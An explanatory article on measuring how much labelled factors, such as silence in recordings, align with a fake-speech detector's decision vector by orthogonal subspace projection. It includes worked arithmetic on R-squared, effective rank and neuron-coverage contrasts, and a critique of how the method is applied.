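# Measuring how much labelled factors explain a classifier's decision by subspace projection

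## What does the method measure, and what does a reader need to know first?

Subspace projection measures how far a neural network's classification coincides with a property that people have labelled in the data. An analyst represents the classifier's decision as a vector, an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and the labelled property as a smaller space inside that one. The explained ratio is the share of the arrow that lies in the smaller space, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Subspace Projection*, applied the method to speech models used to build detectors of fake speech.

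Such a detector sorts recordings into bona fide speech, which a person spoke, and spoofed speech, which a machine synthesised or converted to pass as genuine. Many builders train and test their detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a public benchmark. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found that the benchmark's genuine recordings tend to have much longer silences at the start and end than the fakes. A small network given only the length of the opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. (This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected; guessing gives 50%.) A detector given the whole recording can therefore score well partly by using silence, and the score does not show how much silence contributed. Its builders would like to know how much the detector's separation of genuine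 from fake overlaps with the separation of silence from speech.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit outputs a number, called its activation, for a given input. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, worked with a speech model called WavLM Base, in which each of twelve layers outputs 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Averaging over time gives one list of 768 numbers per layer for the whole recording. A list of two numbers can be treated as a point on a page, and a list of three as a point in a room. In the same way, a list of 768 is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where the same rules for lengths and angles hold.

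A linear classifier turns such a list into a score. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products, which gives the dot product of the two lists, and then adds a constant. With activations (4, 1, 2) and weights (3, −1, 0), the dot product is 12 − 1 + 0 = 11. The classifier labels the input "spoofed" if the score is above some threshold and "genuine" if it is below. The weights also form a vector, which points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Adding (1, 3, 0) to the activations changes the score by 3 − 3 = 0. Two vectors whose dot product is zero are orthogonal, or at right angles, so any change in the activations that is orthogonal to the weight vector leaves the score unchanged.

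The decision vector is the direction that represents the choice between two classes. One candidate is the weight vector. Another is the mean representation of the spoofed recordings minus the mean for the genuine ones, which points from the centre of the genuine group to the centre of the spoofed group. Xiao and colleagues use a difference of this sort, computed from statistics on which units respond most strongly to each class. It suits their purpose because they wanted to examine speech models separately from any classifier that might be attached.

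The same subtraction gives directions for a labelled property. A label's class contrast is the difference between its average representation and that of the other labels in its group. With two labels, such as silence and speech, the two contrasts point in opposite directions along a single line. A property with more labels, such as the type of attack (text-to-speech, voice conversion and so on), has several contrasts, and no single direction covers them all. The set of all weighted sums of these contrasts is a subspace, which is a line if there is one independent direction, a plane if there are two, and so on.

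The orthogonal projection of a vector onto a subspace is the point of the subspace nearest to the vector's tip. For example, the projection of (3, 4, 12) onto the plane of points whose third coordinate is 0 is (3, 4, 0), because the squared distance from the tip to a point (a, b, 0) is (3 − a)² + (4 − b)² + 12², which is smallest when a = 3 and b = 4. The remainder, (0, 0, 12), is perpendicular to the plane, so by Pythagoras' theorem the vector's squared length of 169 is the sum of 25 inside the plane and 144 outside it. If the vector is a decision vector and the plane belongs to a labelled property, the explained ratio is 25/169, or about 0.15, and the part outside the plane is the residual.

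### Why the labels come from outside the model

A factor here is an annotated property of the data with two or more labels. Xiao and colleagues use nine factors, six of which come from the records that accompany the datasets, including the speaker's gender, the type of attack and the codec that compressed the sound. They compute labels for the other three from the sound itself. For example, they label stretches at the beginning or end of a recording as silence if they are 30 decibels quieter than its loudest part, and label everything else as speech.

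The ratio is meaningful because none of these labels depends on what the detector does. If an analyst defined silence as whatever pushes the detector towards "genuine" in a quiet passage, silence would overlap with the decision by definition, and we would learn nothing about silence from the ratio. Other methods search a network's activity for prominent directions without using labels, and the analyst names them afterwards. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) excludes these methods because they cannot start from a concept chosen in advance.

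The labels need not come from the training data. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept such as "striped" by supplying examples, and in some experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. No method of this family can measure a factor for which nobody has supplied labels. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, point out that an explanation is only as good as the set of concepts behind it. A large residual in a fake-speech detector may consist of genuine traces of synthesis, or of another shortcut that nobody labelled.

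Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, need no such labels. They colour the parts of an input to which the classifier's output is most sensitive, such as the pixels of a picture or the moments of a recording, but they don't identify the property it responds to. A map for a fake-speech detector might highlight the first half-second without showing whether the detector responds to the length of the pause there or to the faint background noise in it. The difference matters because Müller and colleagues regard the noise as fair evidence of a genuine recording and the uneven length as a defect of the dataset. Kim and colleagues add that each map covers a single picture, so someone has to inspect many maps to reach a conclusion about a class, and that the user cannot control which concept a map picks out. Subspace projection gives one number per named factor for a whole dataset, but it is only as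 specific as its labels. A factor that contrasts silent stretches with speech cannot separate the length of a pause from its sound either.

### Encoded, aligned, used

Three claims about a factor are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that the network's representation encodes it, that the factor's direction aligns with the decision, and that the network's output depends on it.

Researchers usually measure encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. If a probe can predict a speaker's gender from the activations for recordings it has not seen, the activations contain information about gender. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend simple probes, because a flexible one may succeed through its own computation. As a control, they also recommend training the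 same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. The choice of test data matters too. Rane and colleagues tested a skin-cancer classifier on images into which they had inserted a microscope lens, an artefact absent from its training data. As they strengthened the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test images, a linear probe assigned more importance to the lens, although the classifier could not have learned to rely on it.

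Users of probes have often concluded more than this. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique, reports a belief that linear probes reveal features the original model uses, and notes that some such beliefs are better supported than others. Barez and colleagues reject the inference outright because a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a similar problem in research on human vision, where researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised it.

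*Alignment* depends on the angles between weight vectors, and it can be near zero even for a property that a probe detects easily. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) trained a network to recognise four standard views in fetal ultrasound (head, abdomen, femur and thorax), then froze it and trained a probe to tell from its activations which scanner had produced an image. The probe's AUROC was 91.4%, where guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Yet the weight vectors for the views were nearly orthogonal to those for the scanners. The study then discarded images until most pictures of each view came from a single scanner, and trained again. Alignment rose, most clearly in a network that learned both tasks at once, but accuracy hardly changed.

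The same work also reports the reverse case, in a model that predicts premature birth. Birth weight aligned strongly with the prediction, as a doctor might expect, but the probe could barely read birth weight from the activations (61.2%). The researchers rightly dismiss the alignment as meaningless, because the angle to a factor's direction matters only if that direction encodes the factor.

Whether the output *depends* on a factor is a causal question. Answering it requires an intervention, which means changing the input or the internal activity and checking whether the output changes. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum. A linear probe read the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer almost perfectly. But when they replaced the activity along the energy direction with the value from a different state, the prediction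 changed no more than when they did the same along a random direction. The output can also depend on activity in which a probe finds little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in a vision model that counts objects, replacing the activity in some parts of the middle layers flipped the count, although probes recovered hardly any information about the count there. For silence, the simplest intervention is to cut it out of the recordings. When Elabid and Arar trimmed the ends of the test recordings only, the equal error rate of classifiers trained with silence rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

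The explained ratio measures only how closely the decision vector aligns with a factor's subspace. A ratio of 0.3 for silence would mean that three tenths of the decision vector's squared length lies in the silence subspace. It would not mean that silence determines 30% of the detector's decisions, or that accuracy would fall by any particular amount without it. Xiao and colleagues describe their method as quantifying which factors the speech models "rely on", but a projection can't establish that, because reliance concerns what happens to the output when the factor changes, and the method doesn't change the factor.

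### Properties as linear directions

Everything so far assumes that a property of the data corresponds to one or a few directions in the space of activations, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The best-known example comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". There is some reason to expect this, since much of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, which cause little distortion to a property that lies along a straight line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes this argument and lists sentiment, truthfulness and gender among the properties for which researchers have found single predictive directions.

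The evidence is more mixed than the king-and-queen example suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak one, that they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have nearly ruled out the strong version. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one kind of recurrent network stores a word's position in concentric layers. The weak version is hard to refute, so Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Results can also depend heavily on how the labels are defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear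 probes were 62 to 75% accurate when pieces were labelled "black" and "white", and 99% accurate when they were labelled "mine" and "yours".

Subspace projection handles some non-linear encodings better than others. A circle has no single direction, but it lies in a plane, so a two-dimensional subspace can contain it. If two classes form concentric rings, however, their averages coincide, their class contrast is zero, and a subspace built from averages misses the property. A low ratio can therefore mean either that the factor has little to do with the decision or that the network encodes it in a shape that averages do not capture. A non-linear probe that succeeds where a linear one fails suggests the second explanation, though Barez and colleagues advise caution even then, because a sufficiently flexible probe can construct a property out of noise.

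## How is the explained ratio calculated?

The calculation starts from a decision vector d and one direction for each label of a factor. Both come from the network's activations, and the arithmetic is the same however the analyst obtained them. It has four steps:

1. Divide d by its own length, so that its new length is 1.
2. Stack the label directions in a matrix F, with one row per label.
3. Find an orthonormal basis for the factor subspace. This is a set of vectors that have length 1, lie at right angles to one another, and span the same subspace as the rows of F. Write them as the columns of a matrix Q.
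4. Take the dot product of d with each column of Q, square these numbers and add them up.

The result is the explained ratio, E = ‖Qᵀd‖², which is the squared length of Qᵀd, the list of dot products. Step 3 is necessary because label directions are rarely at right angles to each other, so adding up their own squared dot products with d would count the parts they share more than once.

Step 3 uses singular value decomposition, a standard routine in numerical software. It first finds the direction along which the rows of F extend furthest, as measured by the sum of their squared dot products with it. It then repeats this search among directions at right angles to those already found, until the directions account for all of F. The square root of each sum is a singular value, and Xiao and colleagues put every direction with a non-zero singular value into Q.

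The matrix P = QQᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace at right angles, so E is also the squared length of Pd. An oblique projection, which moves vectors onto the subspace at a slant, can make a vector longer. For example, projecting (1, 1) onto the horizontal axis along the direction (1, −1) gives (2, 0), which raises the squared length from 2 to 4 and implies an impossible share of 200%. Naowarat and colleagues point out that LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from a network's activations, generally uses an oblique projection. An analyst who takes a subspace from such a method still has to build Q for it.

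The formula can also be applied beyond speech and classifiers. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, apply it to language models under the name "coverage". They built 20-dimensional subspaces from texts expressing opposite sentiments or opposite political stances, leaving out one group of texts each time, and measured how much of the difference between the left-out group's two averages fell inside the subspace. Coverage was 96.0% for sentiment in Qwen 2.5 3B and 30.3% for political stance in OLMo 3 7B.

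### A worked example

In a simple example, d = (2, 1, 2)/3, which already has length 1, and a factor has two labels, whose contrasts are (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The factor's subspace is the first axis, so Q has one column, (1, 0, 0). The dot product of this column with d is 2/3, so E = (2/3)² = 4/9, or about 0.44.

Suppose another factor has three labels, whose contrasts are (1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0). They point to the corners of an equilateral triangle in the plane of the first two axes. Their dot products with d are 0.67, −0.04 and −0.62, and the squares of these add up to 0.83. This sum is too large because the three directions lie in a two-dimensional plane, so they overlap and count parts of d more than once. With the first two axes as the columns of Q, the dot products are 2/3 and 1/3, and E = 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, or about 0.56.

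The three-label factor has the higher ratio because its plane contains the whole of the two-label factor's line. The extra axis contributes 1/9.

### The ratio as an R-squared

E equals the uncentred R-squared of a least-squares regression in which each coordinate is an observation, the entries of d are the values to predict, and the label directions are the predictors. Least squares finds the weighted sum of label directions closest to d, which is the projection. The uncentred R-squared is the squared length of the fitted values divided by the squared length of the original values. In their econometrics textbook, Davidson and MacKinnon (2021) show that it also equals 1 minus the residual's share of the squared length, and the squared cosine of the angle between the original vector and its projection. For the three-label factor, the fitted values are (2/3, 1/3, 0) and the residual is (0,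 0, 2/3). The residual's squared length is 4/9, which is 1 − E.

To check one's code, E can be compared with the uncentred R-squared that the Python library statsmodels reports when a regression has no constant term. The two should match. If the regression includes a constant, statsmodels subtracts the mean first and returns a different figure.

Statisticians usually prefer the centred version because the uncentred one can be high even when the factors explain little of the variation. The course notes *(Centered) coefficient of determination* regress temperatures on the year and get an uncentred R-squared of 0.9991, although the year explains only 8.54% of the variation around the mean. The temperatures are in Fahrenheit and lie far from zero, so a constant alone accounts for nearly all of their squared length. A decision vector d that is the difference between two class averages largely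 avoids this problem, because whatever the classes have in common cancels out and zero means "no difference". The problem would return if d were the average of the spoofed recordings alone.

E inherits several properties from R-squared:

- Rescaling d or any label direction leaves E unchanged, and so does replacing the label directions with other vectors that span the same subspace.
- Adding a predictor never lowers R-squared, so adding a label to a factor never lowers E as long as the other labels' averages stay the same. An analyst can therefore raise the ratio simply by making the labels finer.
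- The adjusted R-squared, which corrects for the number of predictors, hardly helps. Davidson and MacKinnon note that it is very close to the ordinary version unless the predictors are numerous relative to the observations, and here a handful of labels faces thousands of coordinates.

Davidson and MacKinnon also warn against comparing R-squared between different datasets, because the total in the denominator changes. The same problem affects comparisons of E between models. If training changes a decision vector from (2, 1, 2) to (2, 1, 1), the ratio for the first axis rises from 4/9 to 4/6 because the third component shrank, while the first stayed at 2. A rise in E therefore doesn't by itself show that the model makes more use of silence, and the unnormalised components are needed to check.

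### Why m labels give at most m − 1 dimensions

The subspace for a factor with m labels has at most m − 1 dimensions, because the factor's m contrasts sum to zero. In that sum, each label's average appears once with weight 1, in its own contrast, and m − 1 times with weight −1/(m − 1), in the contrasts of the other labels. Any one contrast is therefore minus the sum of the others and adds no new direction. The subspace has fewer than m − 1 dimensions if the remaining contrasts are also linearly dependent.

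Xiao and colleagues rescale each contrast to length 1, so the rows of F no longer sum to zero. The limit still holds because a weighted sum of the rows is zero. It also applies to probes that sort activations into several classes. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives k − 1 as the maximum rank for k classes, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses 15 directions for a 16-class part-of-speech probe.

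The dependence between contrasts also means that their regression coefficients are not unique, because adding the same number to every coefficient of the unscaled contrasts leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The projection is still unique, so this does not affect E, but it matters for dividing E among the labels. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes an older method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which writes a class's weight vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a residue and uses the weights to credit each concept with part of the network's output. The paper's adaptation of this method assumes that no concept vector is a weighted sum of the others, and a full set of contrasts does not meet this condition.

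### Two labels give a squared cosine

With two labels, the subspace is a line, and E is the squared cosine of the angle between d and that line. An explained ratio of 14% corresponds to a cosine of 0.37 and an angle of about 68 degrees. For a subspace with more dimensions, E is the squared cosine of the angle between d and its projection onto the subspace.

Some researchers report lengths without squaring them. Desai and Narendra (2026), in *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction*, wanted to predict whether synthetic images would be useful for training a classifier. They subtracted the representation of each real image from that of its synthetic version, and projected the weight vector of a classifier trained on real images onto the span of these differences. Their score is 1 minus the length of the residual divided by the length of the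 weight vector. For an exact projection this equals 1 − √(1 − E), which is always below E except at 0 and 1:

| Explained ratio E | Angle | Residual length, √(1 − E) | Score on Desai and Narendra's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84° | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.14 | 68° | 0.927 | 0.073 |
| 0.25 | 60° | 0.866 | 0.134 |
| 0.50 | 45° | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| 0.75 | 30° | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A factor with a ratio of 0.14 leaves a residual with 93% of the decision vector's length. Both numbers are correct, and a reader who sees only one of them may come away with quite a different impression. (Desai and Narendra's published scores follow this conversion only roughly, because they estimate the projection with ridge regression, which shrinks it a little.)

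Squaring also hides the sign. If silence has an explained ratio of 0.14, the detector's "spoofed" direction may point towards silence or away from it, and E is the same. More information is lost when a factor has several labels, because each label has its own sign. In a speech model called XLSR, tested on the newer benchmark ASVspoof 5, Xiao and colleagues found that the contrast for text-to-speech attacks had a cosine of 0.73 with the direction for *genuine* speech. The contrast for adversarial attacks, in which the attacker adds a disturbance to synthetic speech to mislead detectors, had a cosine of 0.56 with the direction for spoofed speech. The explained ratio for "type of attack" cannot show that these two kinds of fake lean towards opposite classes. An easy way to show this is to print the signed cosine for each label next to E, although the squares of these cosines do not add up to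 E, as the triangle example showed.

### Effective rank and the per-rank ratio

A factor with many labels has more dimensions that can capture part of the decision vector, so Xiao and colleagues divide E by the effective rank of F before comparing factors. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced this measure for signal processing. The calculation first divides each singular value of F by the sum of them all, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. It then computes the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero if one share is 1 and grows as the shares become more even. The effective rank is eᴴ.

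For singular values of 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.562, and the effective rank is about 1.75, compared with an ordinary rank of 2. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial for psychologists, explains effective dimensionality as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. In those terms, this factor's spread over its plane is equivalent to an even spread over about 1.75 dimensions. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

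In the worked example, the triangle's three contrasts extend equally in every direction of their plane, so the singular values are equal and the effective rank is 2. The per-rank ratio of the three-label factor is 5/9 ÷ 2 = 5/18, or about 0.28. The two-label factor has an effective rank of 1, so its per-rank ratio remains 4/9. The three-label factor therefore has a higher E than the two-label factor but a much lower per-rank ratio.

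When the singular values are equal, the per-rank ratio is the average squared cosine between d and the columns of Q, here the average of 4/9 and 1/9. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* likewise averages a measure of gain over a probe's directions, dividing by the number of directions. When the singular values are unequal, Xiao and colleagues' version is no longer an average, because its denominator depends on the singular values but its numerator does not.

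The denominator also depends on choices that do not affect E. Rescaling a single row of F generally changes the effective rank, so it matters that Xiao and colleagues first give every contrast the same length. Effective rank also has several definitions. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) lists a number of them, some of which use the singular values of F and others those of FᵀF, which are the squares. They agree when all the non-zero singular values are equal and differ otherwise. With squares, our values of 3 and 1 become 9 and 1, and the entropy formula gives 1.38 instead of 1.75. An explained ratio of 5/9 would then yield a per-rank ratio of 0.40 instead of 0.32. In the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, "effective rank" means the number of singular values above a cut-off.

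### A ceiling below 1, and noise that counts in full

Since E cannot exceed 1, the per-rank ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the effective rank. A factor with many labels therefore cannot reach 1 unless all its contrasts lie on a single line. For example, a five-label factor with equal singular values has a per-rank ratio of only 0.25 even if its subspace contains the decision vector completely. A two-label factor that captures 30% of the decision vector has a ratio of 0.30 and would rank above it. The per-rank ratio is therefore not a share of the decision and should not be called "the percentage explained".

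Small singular values can also let noise inflate the ratio. Suppose a factor has three labels, two of which are vocoders (programs that turn a description of speech into sound) with almost the same effect on the network. The difference between their averages is then mostly sampling noise, but it still adds a second dimension to the subspace. Suppose the singular values are 3 and 0.03, and the squared dot products of d with the two columns of Q are 0.10 for the real contrast and 0.05 for the noise. E is then 0.15, a third of which is noise. Dividing by the effective rank barely corrects this, because the noise direction adds 0.05 to E but raises the effective rank only from 1 to 1.06. The per-rank ratio is 0.14, whereas it would be 0.10 without the noise direction. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions would seldom capture 5% of d by chance, but a noise direction could if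 d and F come from the same recordings, because their sampling errors may well be related.

Keeping only the non-zero singular values guards against labels that duplicate one another exactly, but not against highly correlated labels, although Xiao and colleagues write that it does. Highly correlated labels produce singular values that are small but not zero, so the rule keeps them. Rounding errors prevent most zeros from being exact, so software applies a tolerance, but it is usually tiny. By default, SciPy treats a singular value as zero if it is smaller than the largest one multiplied by the machine precision and by the longer side of the matrix. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* uses the same rule. With 10,000 coordinates and standard double precision, the cut-off is about two trillionths of the largest singular value. The noise direction above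 has a singular value one hundredth of the largest, so it is kept.

Desai and Narendra warn of this problem, noting that even slight noise can make a matrix appear to have full rank, so that its rows seem to span much of the space. They use the effective rank to decide how many leading directions to keep, and discard the rest before projecting. This seems better than dividing by the effective rank afterwards, because it also removes noise from the numerator. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also use a gentler alternative, a filter called a conceptor, which multiplies the component along each direction by r/(r + λ), where r is the variance of the activations along that direction and λ is a constant chosen by the analyst. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its component and one with variance 0.0009 keeps less than 0.1%. The drawback is that the result depends on λ.

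### Which figure to report

E measures how much of the decision vector lies in a factor's subspace, and is suited to following one factor with a fixed set of labels across layers or training runs. E tends to be higher for factors with more labels, so the per-rank ratio is better for comparing factors with different numbers of labels, although it measures only how concentrated the overlap is. A third option is to give all the subspaces the same number of dimensions, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues do with 20 directions per concept, but a factor with two labels has only one contrast direction.

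For two-label factors, E and the per-rank ratio are equal. For other factors, a report needs to give both ratios, the effective rank and the cut-off for small singular values, because a reader cannot calculate one ratio from the other without the rank and cut-off. Xiao and colleagues' charts give only the per-rank ratio. For XLSR before any training on fake speech, tested on ASVspoof 2019, they show 14.1% for silence and 1.5% for a frequency factor, which labels each moment of sound by which of four frequency bands are strong. Silence has two labels, so its E is also 14.1%. The frequency factor has 16 possible labels and up to 15 dimensions, so its E could be anything from 1.5% to 22.5%. The published figures therefore don't show whether silence or the frequency factor overlaps more with the decision.

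## How can a decision and a factor be represented in the same space?

The decision vector can only be projected onto a factor's subspace if both have the same coordinates. This takes work for fake speech because "spoofed" describes a whole recording, whereas "silence" describes moments within it. Xiao and colleagues describe every label by the neurons (single units of the network) that respond to it. For each label, they count how often each neuron is strongly active and turn the counts into a list with one number per neuron. This works for any label that picks out a set of moments, whether they make up whole recordings or scattered pauses.

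### When a neuron counts as active

The speech models are Transformers, networks that pass sound through a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains two feedforward layers, and the counts use the output of the first. Researchers often treat this pair as a memory, in which each neuron in the first layer matches a pattern in the input and the second layer supplies the associated content.

The models divide sound into short frames. A neuron counts as active in a frame if its activation is in the top 1% for that frame. This rule comes from *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* by Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024). They ranked activations because GELU, the function many Transformers apply to a neuron's output, has no clear point at which the neuron switches on. They ranked absolute values within a single layer. Xiao and colleagues rank "across all neurons", which could mean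 one layer or the whole network.

Ranking makes the count insensitive to overall activation strength, since doubling every activation changes nothing. But a neuron can also drop out of the top 1% merely because others have become stronger. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) avoids this by measuring the share of a class's sound clips in which a neuron's activation is above zero. The two rules can give different results for the same network.

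There is some evidence that the ranking rule finds neurons the model relies on. Lin and colleagues (2024) used it to find neurons specific to male or female speech in a speaker-identification model, then set those neurons' second-layer weights to zero. Erasing the "male" neurons raised the error rate by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women, and erasing the "female" ones raised it by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. This supports the rule for a selected group of neurons, but Xiao and colleagues use all the neurons.

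### Why each frame gets a token

A neuron that responds to the vowel "ah" would seem to respond to fakes if the fakes happened to contain more of that vowel. Xiao and colleagues guard against this by counting separately for each kind of sound. A quantizer based on HuBERT, another speech model, assigns every frame to one of 500 clusters of similar sounds, and the cluster's number is the frame's token. These tokens divide speech more finely than phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words.

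Lin and colleagues had used phonemes, which require a transcript aligned with the sound. In *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the phonemes with clusters, which need no transcript. But they counted a neuron as characteristic of a group of speakers only if it responded to that group in every cluster, so with 39 or 100 clusters, hardly any neurons in the middle layers qualified. Xiao and colleagues average over tokens instead, so they can use 500 clusters.

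The benefit of the separate counts is less clear. Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote that the reason for them was "not entirely clear" and tried leaving them out when choosing which neurons to protect while shrinking a model. Without the counts, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 51.2% at identifying speakers but rose from 68.8% to 71.6% at recognising a speaker's intent.

### From frame counts to a class contrast

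Suppose there are four tokens, and we follow one neuron through genuine and spoofed recordings:

| Token | Genuine: active frames / all frames | Share | Spoofed: active frames / all frames | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 200 | 3.0% | 5 / 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2 / 400 | 0.5% | 20 / 500 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 3 / 100 | 3.0% | 4 / 800 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 9 / 300 | 3.0% | 10 / 2,000 | 0.5% |

Each share is an activation probability. If activity were random, every neuron would be in the top 1% for 1% of frames, so Xiao and colleagues record a 1 for each token where the share exceeds 1% and a 0 otherwise. The neuron gets 1, 0, 1, 1 for genuine speech and 0, 1, 0, 0 for spoofed speech. Its coverage is the average for each kind of speech, 0.75 for genuine and 0.25 for spoofed.

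Repeating this for two more neurons, and for the labels "silence" and "speech", might give the following coverage values:

| Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spoofed | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Silence | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Speech | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Subtracting the genuine row from the spoofed row gives the decision vector, (−0.50, 0, 0.75). Subtracting speech from silence gives the silence contrast, (0.50, 0.50, −0.25). Both have one coordinate per neuron, and the explained ratio is the squared cosine of the angle between them, about 0.42. In practice, each vector joins the coordinates from every layer end to end. The network that Kawamura and colleagues studied has 12 layers of 3,072 such neurons, which would give 36,864 coordinates.

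The example divides by the number of frames, as Lin and colleagues did. Xiao and colleagues describe their denominator as the total count of the token, but their printed formula sums the active counts of all neurons. In a layer of 3,000 neurons with 30 active in each frame, that sum is 30 times the number of frames. A neuron would then have to be active in more than 30% of frames to pass the 1% threshold, and random activity would give it a share of only 0.03%. Dividing by the number of frames is the only reading that fits their 1% baseline.

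### What coverage misses

Coverage measures how many kinds of sound a neuron responds to, regardless of how often it responds to each. A neuron that is active in 2% of genuine frames and 60% of spoofed frames for every token has a coverage of 1 for both labels, so it contributes nothing to the contrast. A neuron that is active in 0.9% of genuine frames and 1.1% of spoofed frames for every token contributes the largest possible difference, although it would be far less useful to a detector.

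The threshold also makes coverage depend on the amount of data. A neuron that is active at random in 1% of frames exceeds the threshold for about 40% of tokens if each token has 50 frames, and for nearly half of them if each has 5,000. Xiao and colleagues write that a value near 0.01 indicates no preference for a label, but 0.01 is the activation probability expected by chance, not the coverage expected by chance.

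Differences in sample size can therefore look like differences between labels. Suppose a neuron is active in 0.5% of frames whatever the label, and each token has 50 genuine and 450 spoofed frames, which is about the ratio of genuine to spoofed recordings in ASVspoof 2019. One active frame among the 50 genuine frames exceeds 1%, and about 22% of tokens have at least one. Exceeding 1% of the 450 spoofed frames takes five active frames, and about 8% of tokens have that many. The expected contrast is 0.14, although the neuron is equally active in both classes. In a large dataset this mainly affects rare tokens and labels with few frames, and drawing equal numbers of frames for each token and label would remove it.

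Xiao and colleagues also average over the tokens that occur with each label, and these tokens can differ between labels. For example, a neuron that always responds to tokens 1 and 2 and never to 3 and 4 has a coverage of 0.5 for a label that contains all four tokens, but 1 for a label that contains only the first two. Genuine and spoofed speech presumably share most of their tokens. Silence and speech probably share far fewer, so the silence contrast may largely reflect which sounds occur in pauses. The separate counts correct for differences in how common a sound is, but not for sounds that occur under only one label.

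### The additive assumption

Datasets differ in microphones, languages and much else, and these differences affect the neurons too. Xiao and colleagues assume that the coverage vector for label g in dataset D is a sum of three parts:

x(D, g) = c + s(D) + e(g)

Here c is common to all conditions, s(D) is a shift that affects every label in the dataset equally, and e(g) is the effect of the label. For spoofed and genuine speech, subtraction gives

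[c + s(D) + e(spoofed)] − [c + s(D) + e(genuine)] = e(spoofed) − e(genuine).

The common part c and the dataset shift s(D) cancel. With more than two labels, the average of the other labels replaces the genuine term. That average also contains c and s(D) unchanged, so they still cancel.

Suppose a single neuron has a baseline coverage c of 0.30, which shifts by 0.10 in dataset A and by −0.05 in dataset B, and spoofing adds 0.20. Coverage in A is then 0.40 for genuine speech and 0.60 for spoofed speech, and in B it is 0.25 and 0.45. The contrast is 0.20 in both. Suppose instead that the fakes in B come from a different synthesiser, which lowers the neuron's coverage by 0.10 relative to genuine speech. Coverage for spoofed speech in B becomes 0.15, and the contrast becomes −0.10. Averaging the contrasts from A and B would give 0.05, which doesn't match the contrast in either dataset.

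In algebraic terms, the model then needs a fourth part, i(D, g), for effects that depend on the dataset and the label together. The contrast becomes

e(spoofed) − e(genuine) + i(D, spoofed) − i(D, genuine),

and the last two terms cancel only if they are equal. In B they contribute −0.30, which turns 0.20 into −0.10. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because coverage cannot exceed 1. A neuron with a coverage of 0.90 for genuine speech has no room for an increase of 0.20.

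Results from Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the assumption holds better for some labels than for others. They compared the neurons specific to each class across pairs of datasets. Neurons for female voices in one speech collection overlapped mainly with those for female voices in another, and the same was true for male voices. But the neurons for "train" in one collection of everyday sounds overlapped more with those for "wind" in another than with those for "train", perhaps because recordings of trains often contain wind.

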